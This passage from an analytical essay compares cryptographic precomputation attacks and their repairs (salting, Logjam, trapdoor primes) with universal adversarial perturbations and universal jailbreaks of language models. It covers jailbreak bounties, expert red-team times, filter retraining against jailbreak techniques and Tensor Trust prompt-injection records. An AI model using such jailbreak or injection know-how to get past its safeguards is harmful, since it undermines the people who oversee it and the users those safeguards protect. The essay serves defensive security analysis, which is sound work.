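The evidence for GPT-5.6 is similar. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Someone who worked on the FAR.AI study co-wrote that article, so at least one person involved did not take the study's finding of zero to mean that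 the model was secure.

### Rewards and ratings

Some companies pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a bounty that OpenAI announced for GPT-5.5 in April. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's biology questions, each from a new conversation, without triggering moderation. The offer covered only GPT-5.5 in one desktop program, so a prompt that worked on the ChatGPT website would not qualify.

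Five out of five is a stricter test than FAR.AI's 75%. If each question is an independent trial, a jailbreak that works 75% of the time has only a 24% chance of passing all five, and one that works 95% of the time has a 77% chance. The reward shows what OpenAI was willing to pay, not what a jailbreak costs to find, since someone who already had a suitable one could claim the money with very little work.

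Even a jailbreak that is not universal can have serious consequences. F5's *Adversarial Tales* describes how the US Commerce Department imposed controls on an Anthropic model over a narrow jailbreak and lifted them after 18 days. Anthropic argued that every deployed model is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that one such jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has proposed a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ease of discovery corresponds roughly to P, and ease of use to q. But the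 final rating adds the scores together, and a four-step scale cannot show a hundredfold difference in effort.

### Dollars, hours and attempts

| Source | Unit | What counts as universal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Dollars spent on model use | At least 75% of requests in one domain | $58 on Grok 4.5, $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, none found on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Calculated from their figures | Attempts in the initial check | The same | At least 630 on Grok 4.5 and 2,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
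| UK AI Security Institute | Expert time | Reliable across malicious requests, with little loss of accuracy | 10 minutes and over 7 hours on two models |
| The Decoder | Expert time | Every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied | 6 hours on GPT-5.5 |
| Failure First | Reward offered | All five biology questions | $25,000 for GPT-5.5 |

There is no fixed way to convert between these units. FAR.AI's dollar figures cover computing but not wages, while the Institute's hours cover people's work but not computing. An expert's hours can also include a lot of automated searching. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the Institute's team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to one model until it gave instructions it had first refused to give.

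For the best-defended models, expert time can still be roughly converted to money. Six hours of expert work would cost as much as FAR.AI's $14,200 minimum only at about $2,400 an hour. If an expert can break such a model in a working day at ordinary rates, the minimum greatly overstates what a skilled attacker would pay. An attacker without those skills could hire an expert or wait for a finished jailbreak to leak.

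## Before and after a defence: when the attacker has to pay again

A defender who learns of a precomputation attack can change the system so that the stored result no longer works. How long this helps depends on how much work the attacker needs to compute a replacement. If every target changes in the same way, the attacker repeats the one-time work P once and can reuse the new result against all of them, but if each target changes in its own way, the attacker has to repeat the work for each one.

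### Salt on Unix and Windows

Salts are older than rainbow tables. Robert Morris and Ken Thompson described them in *Password Security: A Case History* in 1979, a year before Hellman published his tradeoff. They wanted to stop attackers from hashing a dictionary in advance and comparing the hashes with stolen password files. The Unix system gave each password a 12-bit salt, so an attacker had to prepare 4,096 versions of the hashed dictionary. It also ran the DES cipher 25 times per password, which multiplied c, the computation needed to attack one password directly, by 25.

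NIST now requires salts of at least 32 bits. Tables the size of Oechslin's for every 32-bit salt would fill about six billion gigabytes, so the attacker goes back to guessing passwords. NIST also says systems should make each guess as slow as practical.

A system that adds salts later has only the hashes of its existing passwords, so it cannot salt those passwords directly. It can salt each password when the user next logs in, or hash the old hash again with a salt. Neither step protects a file that someone stole before the change.

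In the 1990s Microsoft introduced the NT hash as a stronger replacement for the LanManager hash, and in 2007 Windows stopped storing the older hash by default. Tables built for LanManager hashes are useless against NT hashes, but neither hash is salted, so attackers had to build new tables only once for all Windows machines.

The NT hash is unsalted because of how Windows computers log in over a network. The NTLM protocol uses the hash as a shared secret key, which the user's computer has to derive from the typed password alone. With a salted hash, the server would first have to send the salt, and every older client would need an update to use it. When Microsoft adopted the Kerberos login protocol, it kept the NT hash as one of the possible keys so that organisations could upgrade without resetting everyone's password. Kerberos keys for the newer AES cipher do use a salt, made from the domain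 and user names.

### Cutting off the targets after Logjam

Adrian and colleagues contrasted Logjam with FREAK, an attack from earlier in 2015 that downgraded connections to 512-bit RSA keys. In FREAK, an attacker took several hours to factor one server's temporary key and could use the result until the server generated a new key, typically when it restarted. In Logjam, the database for a shared prime works for as long as any server uses that prime.

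The quickest repairs left the database intact but let an attacker use it on fewer connections. Administrators disabled export-grade Diffie-Hellman, and browser makers raised the minimum prime length they would accept, in most cases from 512 to 1024 bits. The browser change increased the precomputation needed to attack an up-to-date browser from ten core-years to about six million, according to the 2019 estimate.

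Stopping the downgrade itself required a change to the protocol. Adrian and colleagues noted that signing the choice of cipher suite would have prevented Logjam and several related attacks, and they expected the next version of TLS to fix the flaw. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, fixed it. The server now signs a summary of all the messages exchanged so far, and the browser rejects the signature if an attacker has changed any of them.

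None of these repairs protects traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded. If a connection used a weak prime in 2014, someone who recorded it can still decrypt it after computing the logarithm.

### A prime for each server or a longer prime for all

Servers that still use Diffie-Hellman with ordinary primes can avoid a shared precomputation by each generating their own prime or by all sharing one that is too long to attack. The table compares the precomputation for 1,000 servers in core-years, based on the estimate of six million core-years for a 1024-bit prime.

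| Arrangement | To attack one server | To attack all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared 1024-bit prime | 6 million | 6 million |
| A separate 1024-bit prime for each | 6 million | 6 billion |
| One shared 2048-bit prime | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁵ |

The last row comes from the running-time formula for the number field sieve. The exponent in that formula is about 60.1 for a 1024-bit prime and 81.0 for a 2048-bit one, so the work rises by a factor of

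exp(81.0 − 60.1) ≈ 1.2 billion

which agrees with the Logjam team's figure of about 10⁹.

Sharing a prime can be safe at 2048 bits because no realistic number of targets makes the computation per target small. If a billion servers used the same 2048-bit prime, the precomputation would still take about seven million core-years per server, more than a complete 1024-bit computation. For the 512-bit Apache prime, it took 9.5 core-minutes per server. An attacker also has to finish the whole precomputation before breaking one connection, so someone who lacks the computing power for P gains nothing from a larger n.

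Unlike using separate primes, lengthening the prime also raises q, the work per target. Adrian and colleagues' formula for the descent implies that this work increases several hundred thousand times between 1024 and 2048 bits, which is probably too high. The same formula gives a 95-fold increase between 768 and 1024 bits, but their estimates based on experiments rose only 15-fold, from two core-days to 30.

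Letting each server choose its own numbers creates more chances for mistakes. Besides the unsafe primes already described, the 2015 scans found nine supposed primes that were not prime. They also found 5,741 hosts that used a prime from Java's standard library with the wrong generator, probably because two file formats list the numbers in a different order. With one 512-bit prime, this error would let an attacker learn 290 bits of the secret exponent in about 2⁴⁰ operations. Java's exponents happened to be at least 384 bits long, so the leak was not enough to recover them completely.

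RFC 7919, a 2016 internet standard, provides shared primes in five named groups of between 2048 and 8192 bits. The browser and server agree on a name, which fixes both the prime and the generator, so the browser does not have to test an unfamiliar number. TLS 1.3 allows ordinary Diffie-Hellman only with these groups.

### Primes with a hidden weakness

A long shared prime protects servers only if nobody has designed it to be easy to attack. In *A Kilobit Hidden SNFS Discrete Logarithm Computation* (2016), Fried and colleagues built a 1024-bit prime with this weakness from polynomials with small coefficients. Because they knew the polynomials, they could use the faster special number field sieve to compute a discrete logarithm in a little over two months on an academic cluster.

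Using a longer prime does not fully remove the danger. The faster sieve lowers the constant in the running-time formula from 1.923 to about 1.526. The exponent for a 2048-bit prime of this kind is then 64.3, so the work would be about 60 times that for an ordinary 1024-bit prime, whereas an ordinary 2048-bit prime would take a billion times as much. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that a very large organisation that knew the polynomials could carry out the precomputation.

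Fried and colleagues found no prime with a trapdoor in wide use. They recommend using only primes that anyone can check were generated openly. The RFC 7919 primes qualify because their digits come from the constant e by a published rule, which leaves a designer almost no freedom to insert a trapdoor. Giving each server its own prime would also limit the damage, since a trapdoor in one prime would not expose the other servers. But if every server got its prime from the same dishonest program, each prime could contain its own trapdoor.

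### Retraining image classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to repair a classifier, VGG-F, by training it on perturbations that fool it. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network and trained it for five more passes through its training images, adding one of the ten to an image half the time. Then they computed a new perturbation against the retrained network. It fooled the network on 76.2% of test images, down from 93.7% before retraining.

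A second round of retraining gave a fooling rate of 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring the rate below 76.2%. Retraining also slightly increased the network's errors on ordinary images. The team did not report how well the old perturbations worked after retraining, so the experiment shows only how well newly computed ones work.

If the new search takes as much work as the old one, the attacker has to repeat the work P, and the work per fooled image rises by a factor of 0.937/0.762, or 1.23. The defender has computed ten perturbations and retrained the network, so it probably does more work in each round than the attacker.

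In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) measured the effect of both the old perturbations and new ones. They used targeted perturbations, which make a network give one label chosen by the attacker. These perturbations made a few units in the deeper layers dominate the network's decision. They therefore generated images that produced the same imbalance and trained the network to label them correctly. This used at most 5% of the original training data and took 19 minutes on average.

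Across seven networks, the repair cut the success rate of existing perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two percentage points. The attacker then computed new perturbations with the same settings and full access to six of the repaired networks.

| Network and data | Before repair | Old perturbation, after repair | New perturbation, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
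| ResNet50, photographs (ImageNet) | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG19, photographs (ImageNet) | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, photographs (ImageNet) | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, objects (Caltech101) | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| Average | 77.0% | 2.6% | 23.6% |

The old perturbations were almost useless, but an attacker who repeated the precomputation, P, got a new one that worked nine times as often as the old ones. The effort per success was still about 3.3 times as high on average as in the original attack. It doubled on ShuffleNetV2 and rose tenfold on GoogLeNet.

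These results look much better than those from 2017, but forcing one particular label is harder than causing any change of label. When Sun and colleagues counted any change, the repair reduced the success rate of existing perturbations only from 90.7% to 30.0%, and VGG19 remained vulnerable on 55.9% of images. They did not report a recomputed attack that counted any change, which would have been the test closest to the earlier one.

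They did try perturbations designed to avoid the telltale imbalance, and these succeeded less than 1% of the time after the repair. However, the attacker seems to have computed them on the original network. The evidence is the result with the avoidance setting at zero, which makes the attack the ordinary one. Its success rate on the repaired ResNet50 was 0.1%, compared with 11.5% for a perturbation computed on that repaired network. An attacker who both knew the defence and searched again on the repaired network might do better than either test suggests.

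The defender may work faster than the attacker. Sun and colleagues report that computing one perturbation with the 2017 algorithm took more than 40 minutes, while repairing the same network took less than ten. They used a different algorithm for the recomputed attacks and did not say how long it took.

Retraining a classifier is more like switching from the LanManager hash to the NT hash than like adding a salt, because all users get the same new network and the attacker needs only one new perturbation.

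### Randomness as a possible counterpart of salt

A defence that treats every image differently might come closer to a salt. DensePure adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, repeats this with different random seeds, and takes a majority vote on the resulting labels. In tests by Sun and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of existing universal perturbations to 1.0%. But accuracy on ordinary images fell by 12.1 percentage points, and each decision took longer because the system processed several versions of the image. The team did not report recomputing any attack against DensePure.

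Without that test, the comparison with salt is only a suggestion. Hashing the same password with two different salts gives hashes with no useful relation to each other, but two runs of a denoiser must still have a great deal in common, because the classifier would be useless if they didn't give the same label for most ordinary images. An attacker can try to find a perturbation that works on average over many random seeds, and would then not need to know which ones the system will use.

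Some evidence suggests that randomness makes this search harder without preventing it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) studied defences against adversarial patches, visible patterns that an attacker places in a scene. Attackers who designed their patches with full knowledge of a defence could substantially evade existing defences. Defences with random or complex components held up relatively well, partly because the randomness made it difficult to calculate how to improve a patch. This is a practical obstacle to one type of search, whereas a long salt also defeats searches that nobody has thought of yet, at least under the assumptions of the salting theorem.

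### Patching known jailbreaks

A company that discovers a jailbreak can easily block its exact text, but an attacker may get the same result by changing a few words. A useful repair therefore has to cover the underlying technique. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a repair based on one example generalises to other attacks.

In one study, researchers used six jailbreaking techniques against three language models, each with a separate filter that checked incoming requests. Given one successful example of each technique, another language model wrote 1,000 similar attempts for other harmful requests. The researchers compared five ways of using this material, and retraining the filter on it worked best. Retraining cut the success rate of new prompts using the same techniques by 99.6% on average. For altered versions of the techniques, which were not in the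 filter's training data, the success rate fell by 93.6%.

Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the team retrained the filter only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time across both kinds of test. With 1,000 generated examples per technique, the rate was about 1.3%. Another method, which wrote rules to match patterns in the text, also worked well against the same techniques but did much worse on the altered ones, as one would expect if the rules partly captured the wording.

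In the cost formula, a 93.6% fall in s means that an attacker who already has an altered version needs about 16 times as many attempts per success. The experiment does not show how much work it takes to find an alteration that works well against the new filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who knew about their method might design new techniques to get around it, and left this to further research. The result is therefore closer to the test of old perturbations on a repaired classifier than to the test of recomputed ones.

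The method also requires the company to notice a successful jailbreak and respond before it does serious harm. Peng and colleagues considered the method less suitable where a single harmful answer could cause great damage. One practical advantage over the repairs to Diffie-Hellman is that a company running a model on its own servers can update the filter for all users at once, whereas thousands of administrators had to replace their own weak primes. The company cannot do this for a model that people have downloaded.

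The online game Tensor Trust provides records of many defenders making their own repairs. Players wrote instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account and tried to break into other players' accounts with prompt injections, texts that make a model disregard its instructions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024 in *What Victims Take Away*. The game showed players the full text of every attack on their account.

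When players returned within a week of a break-in, they changed their defence in 78% of cases. After such changes, the success rate of the exact attack text fell from 86% to 36%, so many repairs failed to stop even an exact copy. The team also grouped similarly worded attacks into families, and the same family's success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to its success against other defenders. These figures are weak evidence of how well a company could patch a current model, because the players were amateurs rewriting instructions, mostly for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and nobody assigned the repairs at random. The families also depend on shared sequences of characters, so they would miss the same technique in entirely different words.

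The records that helped players repair their accounts also helped them attack others. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had not reached them. In 23.2% of the successful attacks where the model granted access directly, the attacker used a text they had previously received. Repairing one account left the text just as useful against everyone else, and players who copied it skipped the initial work of devising it. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether security tools should describe a technique to its victims without showing the full text.

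How much a repair covers also determines how many the defender needs. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers a finite list of N attacks that a defender discovers at random. If each repair blocks only the attack just discovered, finding and blocking all of them takes an average of

N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

discoveries. For 1,000 attacks, this is about 7,500, because towards the end almost every discovery is of an attack already blocked. If the same attacks fall into ten equally large families and each repair blocks a whole family, the average is about 29. In practice nobody has a complete list of possible jailbreaks, and a new technique can add a family that no earlier repair covers.

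### Whether any setting works like key length

The designer of a cryptographic system can choose roughly how much one-time computation an attack will require. Doubling the number of times a system repeats a password hash doubles the work of building a table, and the designer can estimate how much work a longer prime adds from the running-time formula for the number field sieve. No setting with a comparable effect is known for classifiers or language models.

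In Peng and colleagues' method, success rates fell as the number of generated examples increased. That number controls s for techniques the defender has already seen, but not the work of finding a new one. The success rate was about 40% lower when the most capable model tested wrote the examples than when the least capable did, though it did not fall steadily from one model to the next.

The retrained classifiers are even less predictable. After Sun and colleagues applied the same repair to two ResNet50 networks, new perturbations succeeded on 11.5% of images for the network trained on photographs and 36.9% for the one trained on satellite images. A defender could not have predicted these rates from the method. The UK AI Security Institute likewise learned of the 40-fold increase in expert time only by testing finished models.

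Cryptographic estimates are also inexact. The 2015 figure for a 768-bit prime was seven times too high, and a better algorithm or a large quantum computer could make present key lengths inadequate. But a designer can allow for an error of known size by lengthening the prime. Adding about 140 bits to a 2048-bit prime multiplies the precomputation work by ten, according to the running-time formula. A company that wanted the same margin for a language model would have to strengthen its safeguards, hire people to attack them, and measure how much longer the attacks took.
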